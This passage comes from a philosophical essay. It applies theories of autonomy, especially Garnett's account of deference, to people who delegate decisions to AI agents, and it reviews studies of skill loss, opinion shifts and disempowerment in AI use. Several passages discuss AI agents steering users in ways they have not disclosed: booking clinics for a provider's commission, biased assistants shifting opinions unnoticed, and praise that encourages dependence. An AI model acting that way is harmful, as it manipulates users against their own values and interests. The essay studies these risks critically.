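Oshana is concerned with the power other people could use against a person. In *Ghost-Written Lives*, Garnett considers deference that does not depend on such power. The Deferential Wife, as he imagines her, is under no threat, but he thinks her husband still rules her because of how she treats her husband's wishes. This raises the question of whether people who do whatever their AI agents decide are letting someone rule them in the same way.

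### Why deference is hard to explain

Many theories of autonomy hold that a person governs herself when her real self, however they define it, controls what she does. Garnett argues that these theories cannot explain why the wife's deference should count against her autonomy, because deference can belong to her real self. Garnett calls this the problem of the plastic self. Philosophers usually describe the self in terms of ordinary psychology, such as the desires a person endorses, but people differ so much that almost any desire could be central to someone.

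Other theories, such as Stoljar's 2000 account, drop the idea of a ruling self and object that the wife's values are false. Garnett accepts that seeing what is valuable and governing oneself are both good, but he wants a reason to think they are the same good. Without one, the theory may be about something other than self-government. He calls this the intension problem. Sonya Charles narrowed the view to false beliefs that lead to subordination and perpetuate oppression. Garnett replies that someone who believes she ought to sell herself into servitude tomorrow may not govern herself for long, but may still govern herself today.

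Garnett's solution is to treat self-rule as the absence of rule by others, which requires an account of what it is for one person to rule another but no theory of the self. Steven Weimer has objected that this social view of autonomy covertly relies on a non-social one, which Garnett denies in *Autonomy as Social Independence*. Someone might be suspicious of the view because nobody rules a castaway who cannot stop counting pebbles, yet it would be odd to say that he rules himself. Still, the argument about deference needs only the weaker claim that a person loses some autonomy if someone else rules her.

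### Doing something because someone else wants it

Garnett defines practical deference as a disposition to treat the fact that another agent wants something as an especially weighty reason in itself to bring it about, whatever the thing is. That agent can be a person or a "corporate agent", which would include a company. When the wife buys the dress her husband wants, she buys it because he wants it, not because his preference has alerted her to something good about it, such as the price. She would have had just as strong a reason to buy a different dress if he had wanted that one.

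A robber who says "your money or your life" also gives his victim a reason to do whatever he wants. If he had demanded her ring, or told her to stand on one leg, she would have had just as strong a reason to obey. Garnett thinks the wife has this internal side of coercion, a reason to do whatever someone else wants, without the threat. This may explain why deference often continues after the threats that produced it have stopped.

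The comparison suggests that we should not take "in itself" too literally. The victim obeys the robber to stay alive, not because she thinks his wishes matter in themselves. If she is deferring, it must be because she acts on his wish without needing a reason for the particular thing he wants. But then a violinist who plays at whatever tempo the conductor wants is deferring too. Garnett can accept this, because people can defer in one part of their lives and not in others. But practical deference is then more common, and often more innocent, than the example of the wife suggests.

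Patients usually do what their doctors tell them, but Garnett denies that this has to be practical deference. He imagines that his doctor strongly recommends medicine X. While she is out of the room, he sees an email on her screen and learns that she has a long-standing vendetta against him and wants him to take X because it will harm him. He also learns that she judges medicine Y to be best for someone with his condition. If he still wants to rely on her expertise, he should take Y. Doctors usually want their patients to take the medicine they judge best, but this doctor does not. A patient who took X, knowing that she wanted him to take it but judged Y better, would be deferring to her will.

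Garnett distinguishes deference from love in a similar way. A woman who moves her elderly father into her home only because he wants it is deferring to him. If she does it because she thinks it would be best for him, and would refuse if a care home suited him better, she is acting out of love. Garnett can therefore avoid Gerald Dworkin's worry that a demanding theory would make autonomy incompatible with love.

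It can be hard to tell whether someone is deferring. In hidden deference, a person gives convincing reasons for what she does, but she does it because someone else wants her to. The other person may even have supplied the reasons. Garnett suggests watching her over time. If she always finds reasons for whatever the other person wants, and criticism of those reasons makes little difference, she is probably deferring. He thinks this helps to explain why deferential people often fail to be answerable in Westlund's sense, though some openly admit that they defer, and they lose autonomy too.

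In pseudo-deference, a person only appears to defer. Garnett describes a woman who has always wanted a grand house, Chanel clothes and charity fundraisers, and who marries a man because he wants his wife to live like that. She dresses as he wishes, but she would look for another husband if he proposed moving to a beach hut in Bermuda. A delegator might choose an AI agent because it fills her weekends with hiking, and replace it if it started booking the opera. The reviewer is somewhat like this, since she set the agent's aims and reverses decisions she dislikes.

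### Choosing a life of deference

Garnett does not conclude that the wife lacks all autonomy. Using Clare Chambers's terms, he distinguishes first-order autonomy, which is self-rule within the life a person leads, from second-order autonomy, which is self-rule in choosing that life. His example is a soldier who has always dreamt of serving her country and freely enlists during a war. In the combat zone, where the army shoots deserters, she has little first-order autonomy, but she has second-order autonomy because she chose this life.

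The wife resembles the soldier, except that she could set her husband's wishes aside at any time and decide on other grounds. Garnett thinks this voluntary control gives her second-order autonomy, and he sees no good way to deny it. Her values may be false, but people can govern themselves badly, and she may have learned those values from the same people who taught her to be honest.

On this account, most of the six delegators probably have second-order autonomy. The norm-follower learned her norm as she learned her other values, and the drifter can stop whenever she likes. The locked-in user chose freely before she lost her way out, although, unlike the soldier, she did not know what would happen. It is harder to argue that the steered user in version A has second-order autonomy, because her provider influenced her choice to delegate in a way she would not endorse.

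Garnett thinks that second-order autonomy is not enough for a fully self-authored life. In his example, a young man dreams of becoming an architect, but his father tells him to take over the family farm, and he obeys because he thinks it proper to defer to one's parents. He never decides that this was a mistake, but he often thinks about the life he would have had. Garnett says he is more autonomous than a man forced to farm at gunpoint, but less autonomous than one who farms for his own reasons. Garnett compares the farmer to a novelist who decides to use someone else's plot. The decision is hers, but she is less fully the author of the novel than if she had devised the plot herself, and the farmer is less fully the author of his life in the same way.

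The comparison with novels supports Garnett's claim about the wife better than his claim about the farmer. Shakespeare took the story of *King Lear* from earlier writers, but few people would call the play ghost-written, because he chose the story and changed the ending to suit himself. The wife is more like a novelist who writes whatever a friend asks for, chapter by chapter. This novelist does seem to have given up part of her authorship, because she has left the rest of the book open to the friend's wishes. The farmer, by contrast, may have deferred only once, though on something important.

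The farmer's regret may also affect our reaction. Suppose he loses interest in buildings after two years and comes to love the farm. Garnett's argument implies that his life is still partly ghost-written, since his father decided his career. But if he has no regret, it is less obvious that he has missed out on anything. This version is closer to Ruth's case, because she is content.

Ben Colburn thinks autonomy depends mainly on second-order matters, so the farmer can be autonomous as long as he endorses his decision. The idea of authorship may not change Colburn's mind. In *The Autonomous Life*, Garnett himself doubted that talking about authorship was much more helpful than talking about autonomy directly. He later concluded only that if a flourishing life has to be partly self-authored, a disposition to defer makes a life worse in one respect, though it may still be better overall than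 many lives without deference.

### What is Ruth's agent tracking?

Garnett does not discuss AI in these papers, but suppose that Ruth's AI agent books her knee operation at a clinic forty miles away. She goes, as she does for every appointment it books. On Garnett's account, the agent's reason for choosing this clinic partly determines whether she is following someone's will.

The agent may have chosen the clinic because Ruth said she wanted the shortest recovery and did not mind travelling. She relies on the agent to search, but the aim is her own. Her wishes settle what the agent does, so if anyone is deferring, it is the agent. If she had given this instruction three years ago and now hated long journeys, the agent would be carrying out a wish she no longer had, but not anyone else's.

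Suppose Ruth asked for the clinic round the corner, but the agent booked the distant one because it judged that she would be better off there. If she accepts this because she trusts the agent, she is following its judgement, like Garnett's patient. If she found out that the agent had rated a third clinic highest but sent her elsewhere for some other reason, she would want to go to the third clinic.

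Ruth may still have a complaint. Garnett says that he gives weight to his toddler's wish to wear her red shoes almost entirely because it is in her interests to have some control over what she wears. That is reasonable with a toddler, but an agent that treated Ruth's wishes this way would be treating her as a child.

In another version, the agent chose the clinic because the clinic pays the agent's provider a commission. Ruth goes there, as the provider wants, but not because the provider wants her to. She thinks she is following good judgement, so she is not practically deferring to the provider, any more than the patient was deferring to his doctor's will before he read the email.

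It would be strange to conclude that nobody is ruling Ruth. She would presumably object to the commission if she knew about it, so on Garnett's earlier account the provider subjects her to its will, even though she lacks the disposition that makes the wife deferential.

If she learns about the commission and still goes wherever the agent sends her, whether this is practical deference to the company depends on her reasons. She may think the service is worth having despite the commission and plan to leave if the clinics get worse, in which case she is making a bargain. It is practical deference only if she treats the company's wishes, whatever they are, as a weighty reason to act, and few customers do.

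Real agents may track several things at once. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which the company uses in training, sets out the values and behaviour it intends its AI model, Claude, to have. Anthropic wants Claude to treat users as adults who can decide what is good for them, but also to weigh helpfulness to them alongside helpfulness to Anthropic and to the businesses that build products on the model. The company's intentions therefore affect what a user gets, but this does not by itself subject her to a foreign will in Garnett's sense, because she may well endorse an intention to let her decide for herself. An undisclosed commission is different because its success may depend on her not knowing about it.

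### Does the agent need a will of its own?

Software doesn't want anything, so one might think that nobody can be ruled by it. In *Rule by Automation*, Sparks and Jayaram (2022) defend a similar claim about government, arguing that automated systems cannot dominate citizens as an official with discretion can, because the systems have no wills or intentions. A citizen's case does not depend on a program's mood or on whether she has shown it enough respect. Ruth has this advantage over Hill's wife, since she can keep Saturday free without waiting for her agent to be in a good mood.

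Sparks and Jayaram recognise that a program can pass on the will of the people who made it. Their example is a bank whose lending algorithm encodes the bankers' interests, and they agree that such a system would not promote freedom from domination. A public system could promote it if the people's representatives introduced the system, citizens could contest its decisions, and it gave weight only to factors everyone could accept. A private agent that earns commissions for its provider is more like the bank's algorithm. In *Digital Domination*, Hamilton (2025) likewise argues that companies have unaccountable power over people through advertising and social media algorithms. Ruth can therefore be subject to the will of her agent's provider even if the agent has no will of its own.

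It is also no longer obvious that AI agents lack wills. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) suggests testing whether a system is an agent by asking whether we have good explanatory reasons to regard it as having beliefs and desires. A desire, in this sense, can be a representation of a state to be achieved. List thinks many AI systems pass this test. If Ruth's agent finds one clinic full, tries two others and then moves a work meeting so that she can attend, its behaviour is hard to explain without mentioning a goal.

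Having goals would not make the agent Ruth's ruler unless she also acted because it wanted her to, which is what deference means in Garnett's sense. Some users may come close to this. A woman who is fond of her AI agent might go to a concert because she thinks it would be disappointed if she stayed at home. She may really be deferring to it if it wants her to go, but if it has no desires, there is nobody for her to obey, even though her attitude is the same. Garnett explains the wife's loss by her relation to another agent, so in that case he would apparently have to say that nothing rules this woman, although anyone who took control of her AI agent could easily rule her.

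An agent designed only to do what its user wants creates a different problem. Garnett notes that two people cannot practically defer to each other. If each most wants whatever the other wants, neither has a wish for the other to satisfy. If Ruth says "whatever you like" to an agent designed to do whatever she likes, something else has to determine what happens, perhaps her choices from two years ago or a default the provider set.

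### Should she let its judgement replace hers?

Garnett's account leaves most cases of delegation to AI unsettled. He argues that practical deference is sufficient for a loss of autonomy. He accepts that deferring to someone's judgement can sometimes undermine autonomy too, but he offers no theory of when it does. As far as we know, none of the six delegators acts to satisfy her agent's wishes. Even the self-doubter seems to rely on its judgement. *The Social Consequences of AI Delegation* (2026) argues that when people ask a language model to evaluate a job offer or a personal dilemma, its answer often replaces their own reasoning. They are then using the model's judgement instead of their own, which need not involve obeying anyone.

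Garnett's earlier paper fills part of the gap. When someone disagrees with her, a woman with healthy self-confidence may review her evidence but keeps her opinion if her reasons still seem good, whereas a woman with little self-confidence tends to give hers up. The less confident woman may be safe among people who care about her, but an unscrupulous person could easily control her. Ruth's trust in her agent may likewise reduce her autonomy to the extent that it could let someone control her. The reviewer is better protected because she can still check the agent's work.

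Suppose, however, that nobody could misuse the agent. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, considers how much weight people should give a reliable system's output when deciding what to believe. On a view he calls AI Preemptionism, the output should replace the user's own reasons for and against a claim, not just add to them. There is a simple argument for this view. Suppose the agent correctly classifies 90 of 100 payments as fraudulent or genuine, and Ruth overrules it on ten. She improves the total only if it was wrong about more than five of those ten. Unless she can tell which answers are likely to be wrong, she should leave them alone.

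Lange nevertheless rejects AI Preemptionism. Users may assume that a system with an impressive record has already considered everything they know. AI can also shape what people see in ways that make its errors harder to notice. And someone who gives up her own reasons for an unexplained answer ends up with a belief she doesn't understand. Lange prefers a "total evidence" view, on which users give the output a lot of weight but keep their own reasons. By default, they should defer to a system that has proved itself reliable. They should hold back or reconsider if:

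- the question is outside the area in which the system has been validated;
- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees;
- the user has reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

The last condition is hard to meet for someone who delegates as much as Ruth does. The agent apparently did not know how much she cared about Dana, and she could not correct it while she was unaware of the invitations.

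Lange's argument is about beliefs, and he sets aside AI designed for practical problem-solving. The difference matters because an epistemic authority offers reasons for belief and a practical authority offers reasons for action, as *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026) explains. Ruth's agent acts as an epistemic authority when it tells her that one treatment heals faster, and more like a practical one when it tells her to be at the clinic on Tuesday.

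The argument from a good track record can be extended to action, and Joseph Raz argues something similar in his theory of authority. As Owens summarises it in *What Is the Problem with Authority?*, letting someone else decide for you may make you more likely to do what you ought to do anyway. But according to *The Service Conception*, an article about his theory, Raz limits this to reasons that it is better to conform to than to decide about for oneself.

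With this restriction, the argument applies to only some of Ruth's decisions. Getting the dose of an antibiotic right matters much more than choosing it herself. But when she is deciding whether to marry, it may matter more that the decision is hers, even if the agent is better at predicting which marriages last. Her choice of knee treatment falls in between. She can use Raz's condition to work out what to ask about each decision, but she still needs some view about the value of deciding for herself.

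A track record is also harder to establish for decisions about how to live. The bank eventually finds out whether a payment was fraudulent, but it is less clear what would show that the agent was right to move Ruth from the vet's to the freight company. She may be satisfied there in a year, but she might have been just as satisfied if she had stayed, and the agent has influenced what she now enjoys.

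Lange's own view would also need changing, because it would treat Ruth's wish to see Dana only as evidence about what she should do on Saturday, to weigh against the agent's recommendation. The wish is also part of what makes seeing Dana a good idea, and if Ruth decides to see her, that normally settles the question.

Garnett's comparison with a novel can be adapted to a delegator who follows good judgement. A novelist might show every chapter to an editor with better taste than hers, and make every change he thinks will improve the book. She is not deferring to his will, because she would ignore a change he wanted but didn't think would improve the book. Yet after twenty chapters, she no longer seems to be the book's only author. If so, a person can lack a fully self-authored life without anyone ruling her, and Garnett's account explains only one way this can happen.

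A defender of Ruth might reply that the novelist considers each change and could reject it, so the book is still hers. This is a good defence of the reviewer, but only for the decisions she reads about. It works less well for someone whose editor sends the revised chapters straight to the printer.

### Help with deciding

Some uses of AI could make a person more autonomous. Kempt, Colombo and Nagel (2024), in *Human-Machine Relations and Relational Autonomy*, propose that machines can be among the relationships that support autonomy. They imagine a young pregnant woman in a very conservative community who is inclined to have an abortion but cannot discuss it with her family or most of her friends. A chatbot could help her think about what she wants, plan her finances and find a clinic. It might also help her distinguish her own values from what the people around her expect.

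They use decision theory to explain how a machine can help without taking over. Someone is choosing between premium health insurance, basic insurance and none, and thinks that she has a 20% chance of health problems. She rates how good each outcome would be for her:

| | Health problems (20%) | No health problems (80%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premium insurance | 6 | 3 | 3.6 |
| Basic insurance | 4 | 5 | 4.8 |
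| No insurance | 0 | 10 | 8.0 |

She calculates the expected value of each option by multiplying each outcome's rating by its probability and adding the results. Going without insurance has the highest expected value. But people often give too little weight to the future and find small risks hard to understand. Suppose a chatbot helps her imagine being ill without insurance, and she changes her rating of that outcome from 0 to −20. The expected value of having no insurance falls to 4.0, so she chooses the basic plan. The chatbot has changed her decision, but she still rated the outcomes and made the choice herself.

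Kempt and colleagues think that help of this kind can support autonomy, unlike help that removes options or changes their payoffs. But they also think machines should not replace human relationships, because machines match a user to patterns in data and do not appreciate her as a person. They add that if a machine builds and solves a user's whole decision problem, it may hide or neglect her values.

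Ruth's agent lists the treatments for her knee, estimates how she would feel about each result, compares them and books one. A more supportive agent might explain both treatments, ask how much she would mind six weeks on crutches, and leave the choice to her.

However, Kempt and colleagues also judge help by whether the resulting decision represents a person's values and beliefs more authentically. By that standard, an agent that knew Ruth well enough might support her autonomy by deciding for her, since it might estimate her ratings more accurately than she could. To rule this out, they could say that her taking part in the decision matters in itself, as Garnett's idea of self-authorship suggests. Ruth may also have no settled view about spending six weeks on crutches until someone asks her. The agent would then have nothing to estimate, and it would be making up her mind for her if it filled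 in a number.

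## What does research on AI use show about whether these conditions hold?

Whether Ruth's agent works out what she wants or decides it for her depends partly on how AI affects the people who use it. Several of the verdicts on the six delegators also depend on this, because they make assumptions about whether a delegator has kept her skills, where her preferences came from, and what she would think if she knew. Researchers have begun to study these questions, but mostly in people who use a chatbot for a single task, and seldom in anyone who has delegated as much as Ruth.

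The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, reviews much of this work. It describes autonomy as a capacity for self-rule that consists of authenticity and agency. Authenticity is having one's own values and motives, which do not come from manipulation or deception. Agency is having the opportunity, ability and freedom to act on one's choices. Both depend on competence, which includes understanding, planning and self-control. Authenticity is roughly what Frankfurt and Christman try to define, and agency includes some of what Oshana requires.

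### Skill after the AI has gone

One study that Bengio and colleagues cite found that three months after their clinics introduced AI, clinicians were 6% worse at detecting tumours without it. The study was observational, so something else that changed in those months may explain the drop. Another study, with 666 participants, found that people who used AI tools more gave themselves lower scores for habits of critical thinking. But people who dislike thinking things through may be more inclined to use AI.

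Experiments can separate these explanations. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised trials with 1,222 Americans. In the first, everyone worked through 12 fraction problems, some with a chatbot that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and set three more problems. Participants could skip any problem without penalty, so skipping was a sign of giving up. The other two trials had a similar design, and the table gives the results for the final three problems in each trial.

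| Task | People analysed | Solved (AI group) | Solved (no AI) | Skipped (AI group) | Skipped (no AI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a test beforehand | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first trial probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people who were bad at fractions could pass that test by asking the chatbot. When Liu's team tested everyone beforehand instead, the gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to six, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

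In the second trial, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about as many as people without AI. Participants chose how to use the chatbot, so this comparison does not prove that asking for answers caused the lower scores, although the groups had started out about equally good at fractions.

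Studies of other tasks had similar results. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) describes a trial by Shen and Tamkin in which 52 software developers did a learning task with or without AI. Those with AI scored 17% lower on a later test without it, and they did not finish the task significantly faster. Those who delegated to the AI scored lowest. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), Wu, Belem and Fu varied the burden of asking for AI help with logic puzzles. People asked more often when the burden was low, and those who asked did worse once the help was gone. Their scores with AI also overestimated how well they would do alone. Someone who delegates to AI and judges her competence by how well her life is going could also overestimate her abilities, and would then lack the justified self-trust that McLeod requires.

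None of this establishes lasting loss. Liu and colleagues ran sessions of about 15 minutes and tested people immediately afterwards. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) makes the same point about other recent experiments, and mentions a 2024 study that found neither a later loss of skill nor a lasting benefit. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), the evidence does not support claims about whole populations in either direction, because the studies that can identify effects are small and the large datasets do not record people's skills.

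The experiments also tested people on fractions, reading, code and puzzles, not on whether they could still ask themselves how they wanted to live, which is the ability that matters most on Christman's and Walsh's accounts. Liu and colleagues suggest, as one explanation of their results, that once people are used to getting answers in seconds, working alone feels like more effort than it did before. If the same is true of making decisions, an agent could make deciding for oneself feel tiresome even though nobody designed it to, and many people would then be like the steered user. Garnett would ask whether anyone's will lay behind the change, whereas Christman would ask only how the user would regard it.

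The reviewer's habit of checking may protect her less than it seems. Bengio and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions, some of which were wrong. People were less likely to correct the mistakes when doing so took extra effort, and when they viewed AI favourably. The reviewer likes her agent, and reversing one of its decisions takes more effort than letting it stand. She still has the power to overrule it, which is what Oshana cares about, but she may use that power less often than she would want to.

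### Coding, budgeting and knowing what one values

Even a lasting loss of skill might not matter. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) discusses autonomy in particular domains, meaning the capacity to govern oneself within one area of skill or expertise. It requires competence in that area and values that one has formed authentically. A person can lose it in one domain and keep it in others. For example, a programmer who relies on an AI assistant for years may lose the ability to write code alone. Buijsman and colleagues think this may be harmless if she and the assistant together write better code than she used to, since people often give up independence in one task to better reach their larger goals.

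They worry much more about people losing control over their decisions and values than about people losing skills. A lost skill can come back, sometimes as soon as the AI is gone, and people can often tell that they have lost it. A change in values is harder to notice. It is also harder to undo, because the person may have to choose between her old and new values without knowing which are really hers.

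By this distinction, Ruth is like the programmer if she can no longer add up her monthly spending, but she has lost something more important if she no longer has any view about whether to spend the money on a holiday or on a carer for her father. Her agent does the sums and makes that choice in the same budget, though, and doing the sums may have been what used to make her think about her father. So people who give up a skill can't always be sure of keeping the judgement that went with it.

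Buijsman and colleagues also think competence includes knowing when to stop relying on a tool. A radiologist can see that a patient has breathed during a scan and pause it, but AI systems rarely give such a sign when they are going wrong. One remedy is to warn users when a case is unlike the system's training data. Another is to give people work of their own instead of asking them to correct the AI's. Buijsman and colleagues describe a breast-cancer screening trial in which one radiologist and one AI system read each scan separately, and a patient went for further tests if either found something suspicious. Ruth could do something similar by writing down which knee treatment she prefers before she sees the agent's choice.

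### Do users come to think what the AI suggests?

There is fairly good evidence that AI can change people's opinions without their noticing. In a 2023 experiment that Buijsman and colleagues describe, people used an AI assistant that favoured one side to write about whether social media is good for society. Their posts leaned towards that side, and so did the opinions they gave afterwards. Only 10% noticed the bias when it agreed with their own view, and 30% when it did not. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two more experiments, with 2,582 participants in all, in which biased autocomplete suggestions had a similar effect. According to The Transmitter, most participants did not notice the influence, and neither a warning beforehand nor an explanation afterwards made any difference.

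Just reading AI-generated text can affect people. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) tested 2,004 people with mock search results. Those who saw an AI-generated summary shifted their attitudes, intentions and policy support towards its position. The interviews in *Reactive Writers* (2026) suggest one way this could happen. The researchers showed 19 people replays of themselves writing with AI, and found that these writers had moved from thinking up ideas to assessing the AI's. The reviewer does much the same when she reads her agent's summaries. She can reject an option she dislikes, but she may never think of one that the agent left out.

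Buijsman and colleagues argue that a change in someone's values is authentic only if she could, in principle, become aware of it. They worry that many small, unnoticed changes could add up over the years until a person's values conflicted with her deeper commitments. The experiments do not show such a buildup. They measured opinions on public issues soon after people used the AI, and a newspaper article can also shift such opinions. The participants could also have become aware of the influence, since the researchers were able to tell them about it.

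Telling them did not reverse the effect, which is more troubling. They may have reconsidered and decided that the new opinion was right, or the suggestions may have already influenced the thinking they would use to reconsider. The same uncertainty applies to version B of the steered user, who learns what her provider did and goes on as before.

### Delegation in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of how people hand over judgement in practice. It analyses 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's AI model Claude from one week in December 2025. It counts a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements do not reflect her own values, or her actions conflict with those values. Her actions include those that someone else takes on her behalf, so this definition, unlike Frankfurt's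 test, covers the nine invitations from Dana that Ruth's agent declined.

Researchers can rarely tell from a transcript what a user's values are, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured "disempowerment potential". A conversation has potential for distorted value judgements if the user hands moral questions to the AI, for instance by asking whether she is a good person. It has potential for distorted actions if she hands over decisions that involve her values, such as what to write to her boyfriend. A Claude model rated each relevant conversation on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of those given by people, but this is a loose test of agreement on a scale with only four levels.

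Severe cases were rare. Anthropic reports rates of about 1 in 2,100 conversations for value judgements, 1 in 6,000 for actions and 1 in 1,300 for distorted beliefs. Mild cases were far more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

These figures do not measure how many people lost autonomy. On this scale, a user who hands over many decisions in different parts of her life has severe potential for distorted actions, so Ruth would probably get the top rating whatever her values were. The reviewer and the steered user might well get the same rating as each other. Sharma and colleagues would not object to this point, since they say that deferring to someone is not disempowering in itself, and that losing a skill is disempowering only if a person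 needs it to see the world accurately, judge what matters to her or act on her values.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. They found evidence of distorted actions in 0.018% of conversations and of distorted beliefs in 0.048%. Some users had sent messages that Claude drafted to partners or relatives, and came back to say things like "it wasn't me". This is close to what Christman means by alienation, although these users were rejecting a message rather than a lasting feature of themselves. The researchers found no conversation in that week's sample in which a user's value judgements had clearly been distorted, but they point out that they could detect this only if the user recognised it and told Claude in the same conversation. They would therefore miss the steered user in version A, who does not know that anything is wrong.

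### What approval does and does not measure

Claude's users can rate a conversation with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated interactions, Sharma and colleagues found that interactions with moderate or severe disempowerment potential had a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was below average where there were signs that a user had acted against her values or made judgements that were not her own, but above average where she seemed to have adopted a false belief.

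The ratings come from different conversations, and nobody went back to ask the users later, so they don't show that people like handing over their judgement at the time and then regret it. The signs of distorted actions and judgements also often included expressions of regret, so the poor ratings for those conversations are not surprising. The high ratings for false beliefs are more informative, because they show that people can be pleased with a conversation that misled them. The Transmitter describes experiments with a similar result, in which people trusted an AI more when it echoed their own opinions, and often called it "objective" or "fair".

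A thumbs-up therefore measures contentment, and all six delegators are content. To find out whether a user would be alienated from her reliance on AI, researchers would have to tell her how it came about and see how she responds. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) came closest to doing this. In its main study, 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs about political questions. An AI model then wrote its own version from each person's paragraph, notes or rating, and the person could edit it until it reflected their opinion. People preferred the AI's version 63% of the time, and about half of those who preferred it said it expressed their view better than their own paragraph.

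Readers who did not know which version they were seeing thought the AI versions made the writers seem more extreme, more confident and better educated. Most writers did not want AI to make their politics look more extreme. Röttger and colleagues then recruited another 669 writers and showed some of them a warning, for instance that AI tends to make people's opinions seem more extreme. The writers had to acknowledge the warning before editing and again before choosing a version. The warning had no reliable effect on how much they edited or which version they preferred.

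Röttger and colleagues infer that ignorance probably does not explain why people prefer the AI's writing. Perhaps users notice the distortion and accept it to get clearer prose, as Ruth might accept a few bad restaurants in return for free evenings. This would be some evidence that contented users would stay content if they knew more. However, the warning described what AI tends to do to people's writing in general. It did not tell users how they had come to like AI, and clicking past a pop-up is not the lengthy reflection that Christman has in mind.

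### AI as scaffolding

These studies may also make AI look worse than it is, because many of them measure what people can do without it. In *Empowering Patient Autonomy*, Allen, Levy and Wilkinson (2025) argue that a patient can decide autonomously without deciding independently. People ordinarily make decisions with the help of other people, maps and calculators, which they regard as scaffolding for autonomy. They argue that a well-designed language model could support a patient's informed consent by making medical information easier to understand, helping her work out what she values, and fitting the process to her culture. For example, a woman who had a short appointment in her second language could use the model at home to go over the operation again in her first language, and ask the questions she had been too embarrassed to ask the surgeon.

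On this view, testing people without AI is a little like testing a short-sighted driver without her glasses. Koralus (2025), in *The philosophic turn for AI agents*, adds that as life becomes more complicated, people who decide everything without help may become too overwhelmed to act effectively. But if AI routinely frames their choices, they risk living by what he calls "autocomplete for life". He proposes AI that asks questions as Socrates did, so that users reach their own judgements.

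Some of the evidence on skills supports this. In Liu and colleagues' second trial, people who asked the AI for hints did about as well as those who had no AI. They also describe an earlier trial in which practising maths with a chatbot made high-school pupils worse at it later, though a chatbot designed as a tutor partly avoided this harm. Neither trial concerned medical consent, and Allen and colleagues support their view with argument rather than a trial. They accept that AI raises difficult questions about whether a patient's choice is authentic, who is responsible for what she comes to believe, and how clinicians should oversee the process.

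The comparison with glasses is also limited, because an AI that helps a patient work out her values may change them in the process, while glasses do not affect whether their owner wants to keep wearing them. The experiments on opinions suggest that she might not notice the change. The scaffolding argument therefore works best where the patient has another way to check what the AI has helped her conclude, such as talking to her surgeon or a friend. Ruth has few such checks because her agent usually acts without leaving her a conclusion to draw, for example by booking the operation.

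### Testing Christman's condition directly

A better study would ask users about their reliance on AI, tell them how it developed, give them time and alternatives, and then ask again. Researchers could recruit 800 people who had let an AI agent handle their money, appointments and social plans for at least a year. Drawing on Christman's account of alienation, they would first ask each person whether she thinks her reliance has no acceptable place in her life and whether it feels like a constraint she wants to resist.

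Half of them would then receive a history of their own reliance. It might list the dates when an update turned on a new default, the messages that praised them for handing something over, and the kinds of decision they had stopped making. An independent team would write it from the provider's records, because the agent could choose facts that flattered itself. The other half would read an equally critical history of other customers' reliance. If both groups turned against their agents equally often, they would probably be reacting to the criticism rather than to their own past.

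For the next two months, half of each group would keep their usual agent. The rest would use an agent that never praised them and left every optional default off. They would also have a human assistant for chores, so that trying to make their own decisions would not take up their evenings. The researchers would repeat the two questions after a week, two months and six months. They would ask them when the person was alone, after she had talked to a friend and after she had talked to her agent. At the end, everyone would choose an arrangement, with none set as the default.

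Someone who was content at first but disowned her reliance after reading her history would resemble the steered user in version A. If she instead still chose to delegate after reading the history and spending two months with the plainer agent, that would be good evidence that the preference was her own. If people stayed content only while they kept the agent that praised them, the praise was probably distorting their reflection.

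The study would be hard to run, because a provider's records show which features a user encountered but not which of them made her fond of delegating. If the provider had given some features to a random half of its customers, researchers could estimate the average effect of those features, but not the effect on her. They would also need more access than companies usually give. In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside institutions design and run their own studies of Claude usage data, but this study would also have to contact individual users and, with their consent, show them their own histories.

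It would work less well for the norm-follower. She could read an accurate history of how her neighbours taught her to delegate, then spend two months making her own decisions while the same neighbours disapproved. If she went back to her agent with relief, the researchers would not know whether she had examined the norm and accepted it or had just found it unpleasant to break.

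## Where do the verdicts differ, and can more than one be right?

Philosophers would disagree about some of the six delegators even if they knew all the facts, because they disagree about which facts matter to autonomy. The table below applies the main accounts to all six. "Loss" means that a delegator falls short of at least one of an account's conditions for autonomy. Nearly all the verdicts extend the accounts to AI, since the philosophers were mostly writing about people such as addicts, wives and monks. The column for Mackenzie and Westlund covers only their views on how a delegator regards herself and answers for her life. Mackenzie's 2014 proposal, discussed below, adds conditions that change some of the verdicts. Stoljar's column follows her 2000 view about normative competence. Garnett's column combines his views on deference and on being subject to another person's will.

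| | Frankfurt | Christman | Mackenzie and Westlund | Stoljar | Oshana | Garnett |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | No loss: she decided without reservation | No loss: she accepts how she came to delegate | No loss: she answers for her decision | No loss: her belief about the agent is true | No loss: she can stop at any time | No loss: she follows nobody else's will |
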